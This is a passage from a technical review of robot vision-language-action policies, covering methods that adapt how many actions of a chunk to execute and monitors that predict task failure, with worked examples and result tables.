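People usually slow down before they grasp, place or release something, and policies trained on their demonstrations reproduce this. Nie and colleagues' method, PACE, uses only the list of actions and ends the prefix at the first clear slowdown in the predicted motion.

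PACE computes the speed of each arm from successive joint commands, smooths the curve and finds its low points. A low point counts only if the arm first sped up and then slowed down by enough. For example, if a chunk starts at a speed of 0.1, rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.2, the rise is 0.5 and the fall is 0.4. PACE takes the smaller number, 0.4, and compares it with a threshold calculated from the training demonstrations. The earliest qualifying low point on either arm sets s. If there is none, the robot executes the whole chunk.

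The calculation takes 0.06 milliseconds and needs no extra samples, but executing shorter prefixes requires more model calls than executing whole chunks. Setting the threshold requires demonstrations, and the method misses any critical moment at which the arm does not slow down.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, PACE raised the average success rate of π0.5 to 64.2%, while the best of three fixed values, s = 25, reached 57.8%. The gap is large compared with the variation between runs, but this baseline uses one s for all 50 tasks. On more than a third of the tasks, one of the three fixed values beat PACE. For opening a microwave, for example, executing the whole chunk succeeded 60.3% of the time, while PACE succeeded 45.0% of the time. Choosing the best of the three values for each task would close most of the 6.4-point gap.

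On real robots, too, PACE's advantage depends on the baseline. Over three tasks, its average success rate was 70.4%, compared with 50.7% for executing all 50 actions. On the one task where Nie and colleagues also tried shorter fixed values, the success rate was 88% with PACE and 87% with s = 5. PACE needed 84.6% fewer policy calls per successful attempt, which may be the more useful result.

### Accepting only a verified prefix

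Chen and colleagues treat a chunk as a draft and use the policy to check it. Their method, A³, borrows from a technique for speeding up language models, in which a model drafts several words at once and then verifies them. It works in five steps:

1. The policy generates eight chunks from one observation, and the method adds up each chunk's movements to get the path the gripper would follow.
2. It groups similar paths, selects the group with the best combination of size and tightness, and takes the most central chunk as the draft. Each action gets a consensus score for how closely the group agrees at that step.
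3. For each action, the policy regenerates that action while holding fixed all the actions with higher consensus scores.
4. The policy regenerates each action again, this time holding fixed all the actions that come before it.
5. An action passes if both new versions are close to the draft. The robot executes the draft up to the first failure.

If the seventh of ten actions fails, the robot executes only the first six, even if the last three pass. Steps 3 and 4 need only one additional batch, which a compressed copy of the action generator runs in 21 milliseconds. The total time per call rises from 253 to 290 milliseconds. The overseer must be able to hold some actions fixed while the policy generates the rest.

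"Close" means within one standard deviation of that action dimension, taken from the policy's own normalization settings. This limit is so loose that, with chunks of ten on LIBERO, A³ accepted 9.7 actions on average and behaved almost like a policy that executes the whole chunk. With chunks of 20, it accepted 15.9, and its success rate on one LIBERO suite was 72.0%, better than the 64.4% from executing all 20 but far below its 98.6% with chunks of ten.

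On four tasks with a real arm, A³ averaged 84.6%, while the best of four fixed values, s = 15, averaged 79.2% with almost the same number of model calls. The whole gain came from hanging a mug on a hook, where A³ succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and s = 15 succeeded in 7. A³ also changes which chunk the robot executes, because it picks the most central of eight samples, so some of its benefit may not come from the choice of s.

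### Learning when to stop

The methods so far use a signal that should indicate reliability. Xu and colleagues instead train a small network, with 16 million parameters, on whether the robot succeeded. Their Bernoulli-Continuation Policy adds this network to the VLA model, which is left unchanged. The network takes the model's internal features and the proposed actions as input.

The network chooses among eight values of s: 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50. For each of the first seven, it outputs a probability pᵢ of continuing to the next value. The probability of stopping at the third value, 25, is p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃). If every pᵢ is 0.9, the robot stops at 15 with probability 10% and executes all 50 actions with probability 48%. A 40-action prefix and a 50-action prefix share their first 40 actions. This structure builds in that overlap, while a network that treats the eight values as unrelated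 options has to learn it.

No one can label the right s for a given chunk, because the outcome also depends on all the later choices. Xu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning on whole attempts. They run each task instance seven times with the network choosing s and once with s fixed at 50. A failed attempt earns 0. A successful one earns

R = 1 + 0.7·max(η, 0) + 0.3·min(η, 0), where η = tanh(log(C_ref/C)).

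Here C is the number of model calls in the attempt and C_ref is the number in the fixed run. With half as many calls as the fixed run, η = 0.6 and the reward is 1.42. With twice as many, η = −0.6 and the reward is 0.82. Any success therefore gets a higher reward than any failure, and extra calls reduce the reward only a little if the robot needed them. Training then makes the choices from above-average attempts more likely.

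In a simulated mug-hanging task, success rose from 41% with s = 50 to 83% when the reward counted only success, and to 87% with the full reward, which also cut calls from 13.8 to 10.2 per attempt. On this task, choosing how many actions to execute helped at least as much as using reinforcement learning to retrain the part of the model that generates actions, which gave 79% with s kept at 50.

The network adds 2 milliseconds to a 938-millisecond call. Training is the larger burden, and took eight GPUs and thousands of simulated attempts with known outcomes, or 128 recorded attempts for the real robot. Compared with executing whole chunks (s = 50), the network raised success across all 50 RoboTwin tasks from 89.9% to 93.9%. Fixing s at 20 did no better than fixing it at 50. On a real robot, the network raised success over whole-chunk execution from 74% to 92% for grasping a bottle and from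 44% to 84% for hanging a mug.

### How large the gains are

| Method | Benchmark | Policy | Fixed baseline | Method's result | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Action Chunking | RoboCasa, 24 tasks | GR00T N1.5 | 61.2 (best of 5 values) | 62.0 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive Action Chunking | LIBERO | GR00T N1.5 | 94.7 (best of 5) | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| AutoHorizon | LIBERO | π0.5, H = 50 | 95.0 (best for each suite) | 95.3 | 0.3 |
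| AutoHorizon | 3 real tasks, stage score | π0.5 | 92.0 (best for each task) | 96.3 | 4.3 |
| DUAC | RoboCasa, 24 tasks | π0.5 | 51.8 (best of 2) | 52.3 | 0.5 |
| DUAC | LIBERO-Pro, shifted objects | π0.5 | 47.2 (default only) | 49.2 | 2.0 |
| ChunkTrust | RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks | π0.5 | 56.7 (default only) | 63.5 | 6.8 |
| PACE | RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks | π0.5 | 57.8 (best of 3) | 64.2 | 6.4 |
| PACE | 1 real task | π0.5 | 87 (best of 3) | 88 | 1 |
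| A³ | 4 real tasks | π0.5 | 79.2 (best of 4) | 84.6 | 5.4 |
| Bernoulli-Continuation Policy | RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks | LingBot-VLA | 89.9 (default) | 93.9 | 4.1 |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods because the baselines differ so much. AutoHorizon's baseline was a fixed s tuned for each suite or task, PACE's was one of three values used for all tasks, and ChunkTrust's was the default s. The two RoboTwin rows for π0.5 are not comparable because Nie and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, while Huang and colleagues trained one model for all 50. The Bernoulli-Continuation Policy learned from successes and failures on the benchmark's own tasks, and a developer could use the same information to tune s for each task.

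Head-to-head tests also leave the ranking unsettled. Adaptive Action Chunking and AutoHorizon both beat the best fixed value by a little over a point in Nie and colleagues' RoboTwin tests, but fell below the best fixed value by 4.7 and 2.6 points in Ben-Ami and colleagues' RoboCasa tests. Xu and colleagues tried both on RoboTwin along with six other ways of setting s, and report that nearly all eight brought only marginal gains or lowered success. Their LIBERO figures for the two methods are identical to those in the original papers, so their LIBERO comparison probably mixes evaluation set-ups.

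In simulation, these methods mostly matched a fixed s that developers had chosen by careful search. They are still useful when developers can't run that search, or when a robot has to switch between tasks that need very different values. The main evidence that they improve performance within a task comes from PACE's comparison with its own average s and from the learned network, but neither was compared with the best fixed value from a full search on every task.

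### Events after the choice

All these methods choose s from the observation that produced the chunk, sometimes together with a record of earlier actions. Huang and colleagues state that ChunkTrust does not monitor new observations while the prefix runs.

An adaptive method can lengthen the blind interval when the scene looks safe. In the sliding-object example from the first section, with a control rate of 50 Hz and d = 5, the object is still and the arm is crossing empty space when the image is taken. The samples agree and the predicted motion has no slowdown, so the method might reasonably choose s = 40. If the object starts to slide just afterwards, the robot does not respond for 45 steps, or 0.9 seconds, and the object travels 22.5 centimetres rather than the 15 centimetres it would travel with the fixed s = 25.

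The benchmarks in the table hardly test for this. LIBERO-Pro moves objects away from their usual positions, but it does so before the attempt starts, so the first image already shows the change. A high success rate on it is weak evidence that the robot would cope if someone moved the object during a chunk.

A new image also helps only if the policy then chooses better actions. In one of Nie and colleagues' failed attempts, the robot had to open a pencil case before putting a pen in. PACE reduced s to 7 and then 6 near the insertion, so the policy received several new images, but it kept moving the pen towards a half-open case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in A³, whose check does not catch a mistake that the policy makes in every sample and every regeneration.

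A developer can at least limit the blind interval by setting a maximum s that the method may not exceed.

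## Checking a proposed chunk before it runs

Choosing how many actions to execute makes sense only if the chunk is worth executing at all. A monitor at the chunk boundary checks this by predicting whether the attempt will fail. It uses whatever is available at that moment, such as the new image, the new chunk and the unexecuted part of the old one.

Researchers usually evaluate such monitors on recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose three failed attempts score 3, 7 and 9, and three successful ones score 1, 2 and 4. The failed attempt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

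The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working robot uses only one. At that threshold, the monitor should be judged by how many failures trigger an alarm and how many successful attempts trigger one by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%.

### Comparing successive plans

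*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that compares successive chunks where they overlap. With a chunk length of H = 16 and a new chunk every s = 4 steps, successive chunks overlap for 12 steps. In a familiar situation, the image after four steps shows nothing unexpected, so the new plan for those 12 steps should resemble the old one. If the plan keeps changing, the policy may be in a situation it can't handle.

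Since two single chunks can also differ because the policy switched between two good routes, Sentinel compares whole distributions of chunks:

1. At each call, the policy generates a batch of chunks from the same observation. The batch has 32 chunks on tasks with few alternative routes and 256 on tasks with many. The robot executes the start of one of them.
2. At the next call, the policy generates another batch from the new observation.
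3. Sentinel keeps only the overlapping steps of both batches and computes the distance between them. One of the distances that worked well is the maximum mean discrepancy, D = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches). The similarity of two action sequences x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/β), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart.
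4. Sentinel adds D to a running total for the attempt and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and that two chunks have a similarity of 1 if they take the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches are split evenly, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, even though a single chunk from each batch would take different sides half the time. If every chunk in the old batch goes left and every chunk in the new batch goes right, D = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2.

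If the old batch is split and the new one all goes right, D = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. This change may be harmless, since the robot may have just started moving to the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) criticises the test because it tends to treat the moment when a policy settles on a route as a sign of trouble.

In simulation, Agia and colleagues had two robots fold down the lids of a box. The consistency test caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes. With boxes of unfamiliar size, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three other monitors, which measured only how unfamiliar the observations were, raised an alarm in all of those successes. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, the consistency test caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

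### When the policy is consistently wrong

A policy can also follow a bad plan consistently. In another simulated task, two robots had to cover a box with a blanket. When the box was in an unfamiliar position, the policy often put the blanket in the wrong place, even though its successive plans agreed with each other. The consistency test caught only 12% of the failures on this task.

Sentinel therefore runs a second check in parallel, using a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write its own questions about the motion, answer them, and then decide whether the robot is failing. It needs the elapsed time because a half-covered box is normal early in an attempt but a bad sign near the end.

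GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, and Sentinel ran this check twice per attempt. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, but a misplaced blanket usually causes no further harm in that time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a combination of several prompts, the two checks together caught 88% of failures on the blanket task and wrongly flagged 11% of successes.

The choice of model made a large difference, and so did the task. GPT-4o flagged 9% of successes on the box task but 95% on the blanket task. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, but a developer would still have to test the chosen model on the robot's own tasks.

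Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does, so if each check wrongly flags at most 5% of successful runs, the two together can flag up to 10%.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. The developer collects M successful attempts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. For each attempt, the developer records the highest score it reached at any time. (Sentinel's running total never falls, so its highest value is the final one.)
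3. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate δ, sorts the M values from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at number (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With M = 50 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 48.45, which is rounded up, so the threshold is the 49th value, the second highest. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the attempt is at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

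The guarantee covers the whole attempt because each attempt contributes a single number, its highest score. Setting a threshold for each check separately would let false alarms accumulate. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per check and makes 180 independent checks during an attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^180, or 84%. Bringing that down to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 18,000 per check, which is too low to estimate from 50 attempts. Real scores are not independent, since a high score often follows another high score, so the true figure is usually below 84%. Calibrating on each attempt's highest score gives a guarantee that holds however the scores within an attempt depend on each other.

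Scores often start low and rise at difficult moments, so a single threshold high enough for those moments is too lax for the rest of the attempt. A conformal band rises and falls with the expected score. The developer uses some of the calibration attempts to find the average score at each time and the others to find how far a successful attempt's score can rise above that average. The guarantee still applies to the whole attempt.

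Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate, but not that the monitor will catch any failures. A threshold so high that the alarm never sounds would also satisfy the guarantee. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With the 50 attempts in the example, there is a 28% chance that the developer's threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

Small calibration sets limit the guarantee further. With ten attempts, the lowest false-alarm rate a developer can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%, by setting the threshold at the highest of the ten values. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 attempts. In the chair-pushing experiment, Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% with ten attempts, so the theorem does not cover the threshold they used.

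Above all, the new attempt must come from the same conditions as the calibration attempts. A new task, a moved camera or a retrained policy can break this assumption, and a monitor is most useful in those situations.

### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

Failures are hard to collect because they can damage the robot and take many forms. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successes. It checks a score against a threshold calibrated on successful attempts, and they compared nine ways of computing that score.

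The most consistent score, logpZO, uses a flow model like those that generate action chunks, but trained in the opposite direction, to turn observations from successful attempts into Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to land unusually far from the centre of the noise distribution, and the score is the squared distance. The model's input is the two most recent sets of image features and joint readings, and does not include the chunk.

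Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot when the best score was chosen separately for each setting. A developer who has to pick one score in advance can expect somewhat lower accuracy. logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

The real-robot tests also included changed conditions, such as folding a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds set from normal attempts, most of the scores flagged many successes under such conditions, and in some cases nearly all of them. Calibrating on successes from the changed setting worked better, but a developer can only do that for changes known in advance. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked after the camera moved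 by 10 centimetres.

FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, aims to distinguish unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle from those it can't. It raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

FIPER uses two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first's output on observations from successful attempts. The second network's copying error is larger on observations unlike those, so FIPER uses that error as the score.

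FIPER measures the policy's uncertainty by sampling a batch of chunks from it. For each future step, it divides the space around the gripper into small cells and computes the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in each cell. It then sums the entropies over the chunk. If the policy has two clear plans, with four of eight samples in one cell on the left and four in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If all eight land in different cells, it is 3 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, although the policy is less certain in the second.

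FIPER adds up each score over the most recent calls, so a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, with several kinds of threshold:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm (share of the time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
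| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The headline result, in the first row, has a balanced accuracy of 78%, the same as the conformal band in the second row. Unlike the band, its threshold treats each step separately, as in the example with 180 checks, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover it.

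Even the conformal band flagged 16% of successes, although the chosen values of δ ranged from 1% to 10%. Most test attempts took place under deliberately altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover either. The paper also used the same successful attempts to train the unfamiliarity score and to set the thresholds, but acknowledges that the proof requires separate sets.

### Features inside the model

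A VLA model's activations may contain signs of trouble that are hard to see in its output. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise them. At each call to the VLA model, the network uses the final layer's activations to update a failure score. It learns from successful and failed attempts, with one label per attempt.

Unlike the monitors above, SAFE is meant to work on tasks for which it has no training data. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, its simpler version reached an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Calibration was also worse on new tasks, where SAFE flagged more successful runs than the chosen δ allowed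 on three of five benchmarks.

With one VLA model, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score must partly reflect how difficult the starting situation was. That can be useful to know, but an overseer cannot tell from it when to step in.

Training with one label per attempt may add to this problem. If a robot works well for 20 seconds and then drops a cup, all 20 seconds are labeled as failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) argues that this label noise makes detectors worse at both detecting failed attempts and timing alarms, and proposes training and testing them at each moment of an attempt instead.

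### Signals in the actions alone

For overseers that have no access to the model's internals and no time to sample extra chunks, *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers computed from the policy's normal output. The consistency error is the average squared difference between the old and new chunks over their H − s overlapping steps. The chunk magnitude is the square root of the sum of the squared action values in the new chunk, and it is large when the policy outputs large corrections.

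At each call, a network with about 24,000 parameters takes these two numbers, along with the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description, and outputs a failure probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds a conformal threshold.

On new tasks in simulation, ActProbe's average AUROC over the first quarter of an attempt was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. It did much worse when transferred to a real robot. Huang, Li and colleagues trained it on a simulated arm and then ran it on a humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It classified 11 of 24 trials correctly, while random guessing would average 12. SAFE classified five correctly, and a single-sample version of Sentinel's test classified one correctly.

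ActProbe compares single chunks, which Sentinel was designed to avoid. In the box-folding task, Agia and colleagues found that a version of their test without a statistical distance flagged 73% of successful runs with unfamiliar boxes, while the full test flagged 7%. But on simulated kitchen tasks, Huang, Li and colleagues found that the squared difference gave a higher AUROC on new tasks than the maximum mean discrepancy (0.72 versus 0.66). The policies differed, and comparing single chunks is less of a problem for a policy that rarely switches between routes. ActProbe's network can also learn to ignore an isolated jump.

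*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also measures the difference between overlapping chunks, but smooths it heavily to reduce the effect of isolated jumps. Each new value makes up only 10% of the score, and the previous score makes up the other 90%. The method does this because policies change their plans in successful attempts too, and only persistent changes suggest failure. The smoothing also delays the score's response. If the difference jumps to a new level and stays there, the score takes seven calls to cover half the distance, or three and a half seconds at two calls a second.

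A still simpler approach is to look only at the commands sent to the robot. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, did this for three policies in 450 simulated attempts. VQ-BeT, which builds motions from a fixed set of learned codes, and Diffusion Policy each made 200 attempts to push a T-shaped block into place. The third policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), made 50 attempts to pass a cube between two arms. Gupta then calculated how well several measures separated failures from successes, using 100 attempts for each of the first two policies and 50 for the third:

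| Measure | AUROC, VQ-BeT | AUROC, Diffusion Policy | AUROC, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a velocity limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals, which suggest that the robot is dithering, predicted failure for all three policies. Velocity violations did little or nothing to predict failure for Diffusion Policy and ACT, although Gupta says velocity limits are the most common safety check in code for running VLA models. ACT mostly failed by taking physically reasonable actions that did not accomplish the task. For Diffusion Policy, attempts with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, perhaps because successful attempts involve larger and more confident movements. This seems to conflict with ActProbe's premise that large commands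 are a bad sign, and suggests that what a large command indicates depends on the policy and the task.

Gupta computed each measure over the whole attempt, including any back-and-forth movement after the robot had already failed, so the reversal rate has not yet been shown to give early warning of failure. The differences between policies also partly reflect differences between tasks, because ACT was tested on a different task.

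With the velocity limits enforced, the success rate fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops is statistically significant, but 50 attempts are too few to rule out real harm to ACT.

### Cost, access and a common flaw

The monitors differ widely in the access they need and in how much they can add to the inference delay d:

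| Monitor | Input | Attempts needed for training or calibration | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, consistency test | Batches of 32 to 256 chunks | Successes | 1.45 s with 256 chunks |
| Sentinel, video check | Video and task description | None | 14 s with GPT-4o |
| FAIL-Detect with logpZO | Image features and joint readings | Successes | 0.03–0.04 s |
| FIPER | Image features and a batch of chunks | Successes | Mainly the time to sample the batch |
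| SAFE | Internal activations | Successes and failures | Under 0.001 s |
| ActProbe | Last two chunks and task description | Successes and failures | About 0.003 s |
| Reversal rate | Commands sent to the robot | None for the score itself | About 0.00001 s |

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency test, while Agia and colleagues call its overhead negligible. At 50 Hz, 1.45 seconds is more than 70 control steps, longer than a 50-action chunk. Smaller batches of samples are faster but can weaken the test. Gu and colleagues tried it with ten samples, which made calls to the VLA model π0 take 1.5 times as long. The AUROC on new tasks was 0.48 for π0, no better than chance, but 0.85 for a related model, π0-FAST.

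Many evaluations of these monitors are flawed because successful attempts end when the task is done, while failed ones usually run until the time limit, so duration alone would separate them. Gu and colleagues noticed this and, in one of their simulators, compared attempts only up to the length of the shortest attempt at each task.

Scores that accumulate over an attempt are especially prone to this flaw, because longer attempts add more terms to the sum. Römer and colleagues found that such scores detected failures late and mainly from the length of the attempt. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that Sentinel's consistency test usually raised its alarm after an average successful attempt would have ended, so a simple time limit could do much the same job. ActProbe may also benefit a little from attempt length, because it takes elapsed time as an input and the first quarter of an attempt lasts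 longer if the attempt runs to the time limit.

### What happens after the alarm

A boundary monitor cannot react to an event until the policy's next call. In the worst case of the sliding-object example, a monitor that compares chunks cannot detect the movement for 30 steps. If its score needs several calls to build up, each additional call adds 25 steps. Responding sooner requires a monitor that uses new images while the chunk is running, as VLA-Corrector does.

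Even a timely and accurate alarm may not improve the outcome. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, and an alarm makes the robot abandon the attempt and restart. With the detection rates from the first row of FIPER's results, the monitor stops 18 of the 20 failures but also 28 of the 80 successes. The other 52 successes are unaffected. If 80% of the 46 restarts succeed, total successes rise to 89. If only 40% succeed, they fall to about 70. The monitor helps only if more than 61% of restarts succeed. With the rates from the conformal band, which has the same balanced accuracy, that threshold is 47%.

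The restarts could easily do worse than the policy's usual 80%. Whatever disrupted the policy may still be there, and a block that has fallen off the table stays on the floor. Detection scores from recorded attempts don't show how well restarts would work, because nobody intervened in those attempts. *ActFovea* (2026) reports results after intervention. Its monitor checks whether camera images, joint readings and recent actions fit together. When it detects a disturbance that looks recoverable, it constructs alternative observations for the policy and accepts a recovery only after checking the resulting chunk. This raised task success by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 points when its camera images arrived late.

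## Watching execution inside a chunk and cutting it short

The camera view changes constantly while a robot works, so a monitor inside a chunk has to separate the changes that the planned actions should cause from all others. If the gripper closes on a cup and lifts, the cup should rise in the image. If the cup stays on the table, something has gone wrong, even though a cup on a table looks normal.

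*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to take the actions into account. Its monitor uses the latest image and the remaining actions to predict the features of the next few images, meaning the numbers a vision network computes from them. It raises an alarm when predictions and observations keep diverging. The researchers disturbed a simulated household robot and counted an alarm as timely if it left enough time to recover. With false alarms in about 5% of successful attempts, the monitor caught 77.9% of the disturbances in time. A version that predicted from images alone caught 48.6%, and one trained with shuffled actions caught 37.9%.

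Their experiments also show that a check at the start of a chunk can miss risks that later monitoring catches. In a quarter of the attempts without added disturbances, the policy was confident when it produced its chunk, but the monitor later found high risk. Those attempts accounted for 48.4% of all failures.

### Predicting how the view should change

VLA-Corrector, the system from Pan and colleagues, adds such a monitor to an existing VLA model without retraining it. The model's own vision encoder turns each camera image into a feature vector Z. A separate network, M, with about 40 million parameters, takes the current features and the current action and predicts how the features will have changed k steps later:

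ΔẐ = M(Z_t, a_t).

Because the network predicts the change in the view rather than the whole future view, the motionless background largely cancels out. Pan and colleagues train it on demonstrations, so it learns how the view changes when a task is going well.

Once the later image arrives, the monitor computes the actual change ΔZ and the score

E = 1 − cos(ΔẐ, ΔZ).

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so E ranges from 0 to 2. With two features and a predicted change of (2, 0), an actual change of (1, 1) gives E = 0.29 and an actual change of (0, 1) gives E = 1. An actual change of (1, 0) gives E = 0 although it is only half as large as predicted, so the score cannot detect a movement that goes in the right direction but stops short.

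The deployed networks appear to use k = 10. Since the network receives only one action, it has to infer the other nine from the scene and its training.

### Telling a drift from a spike

One high score means little, because a shadow or a brief occlusion can cause it. VLA-Corrector truncates the chunk only if the mismatch lasts:

1. It keeps the latest 15 scores and computes their median m and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from m.
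2. It sets an upper threshold at m + 3·MAD and a lower one at m + 2·MAD.
3. A counter goes up by one when the score is above the upper threshold and returns to zero when it is below the lower one. In between, the counter keeps its value.
4. When the counter reaches five, the system discards the remaining actions and calls the policy. It then cannot trigger again for ten steps, which serves as the minimum time between updates familiar from event-triggered control.

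The scores in this example are invented. The first 15 repeat the sequence 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, so the median is 0.20, the MAD is 0.02 and the upper threshold is 0.26. A single spike follows at step 16, and a lasting drift begins at step 19.

| Step | Score | Upper threshold | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1 |
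| 20 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 21 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 22 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 23 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 5: truncate |

The spike raises the counter to one, and the next normal score resets it. The drift causes the monitor to truncate the chunk at the drift's fifth step. If the chunk began at step 1 with s = 50, the robot has executed 23 actions by then and discards the remaining 27.

This threshold adapts to each task without a calibration set, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and it also rises when high scores persist. If the system had not truncated the chunk at step 23 and the scores had stayed at 0.60, eight of the latest 15 would have been high by step 25. The median would then be 0.50 and the threshold 0.80, so the drift would no longer be flagged. A slowly growing mismatch can also go undetected. If the scores rise by r at every step of the window, the latest score is 7r above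 the median, while the threshold is 12r above it.

On the real arm, which executes ten actions a second, five consecutive high scores span about 0.4 seconds. Generating the new chunk takes another 0.24 seconds, while the robot's action queue is empty. Without the monitor, a 50-action chunk would run for five seconds. Re-planning every three steps would respond in 0.3 to 0.6 seconds but would need almost nine times as many policy calls.

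Each check takes 27 milliseconds, mostly to run the vision encoder, and happens in parallel with the robot's motion. This fits within the arm's 100-millisecond control period, but it would exceed the 20-millisecond control step of a robot running at 50 Hz.

### Guiding the next chunk

After a truncation, the policy may propose the same failing movement again, so VLA-Corrector steers the first new policy call. It takes the change in features that the network predicted since the last stable step before the alarm and subtracts the actual change. If the predicted change was (4, 0) and the actual one was (3, −2), the difference is (1, 2), so the next movement should add 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second.

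The policies in these tests use flow matching, so the system can adjust the velocity field while a chunk is forming. During the guided call, it does the following:

1. It estimates the finished chunk from the partly formed one and takes its first action.
2. The small network predicts how that action would change the view.
3. The system computes one minus the cosine similarity between this predicted change and the desired one.
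4. It adjusts the velocity to reduce that number, and generation continues.

The gradient passes only through the small network, so the guidance adds just 11 milliseconds to a 232-millisecond call. However, the overseer needs access to the generation process. Multiplying the guidance strength by ten lowered average success in simulation from 64.4% to 60.7%.

This correction is meant to bring the view back to its expected course, which makes sense if the gripper has drifted. If a person has moved the cup, the arm may be unable to restore the expected view, and the policy has to rely on the new image. Pan and colleagues add that guidance cannot produce a recovery beyond the policy's own abilities.

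### How much the monitor adds

Pan and colleagues tested the parts separately on MetaWorld, a benchmark of 50 simulated single-arm tasks in four difficulty groups, with π0.5 and s = 50. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 70.5 | 45.0 | 38.3 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Truncation only | 81.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
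| Truncation and guidance | 83.2 | 61.7 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

Truncation alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Guidance helped in three groups, but success on the Hard tasks fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. That group has six tasks with 20 attempts each, so the drop is three attempts out of 120 and may be due to chance.

The size of the overall gain is less certain than it appears from the table. The paper also reports 58.7% and 54.3% in other tables for the full system at s = 50 on MetaWorld, and doesn't explain why the results differ. Both are below the 60.4% for truncation alone.

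Another difficulty is that truncation makes the robot look more often. A policy that always executes 50 actions makes two calls per 100 steps, while one with the monitor makes about four. To separate good timing from extra calls, Pan and colleagues ran 2,500 attempts per method at similar call rates, with the next chunk computed while the robot kept moving:

| Method | Success | Calls per 100 steps |
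|---|---|---|
| Regular re-planning, s = 26 | 61.3% | 3.85 |
| Re-planning when the monitor triggers | 62.4% | 4.08 |
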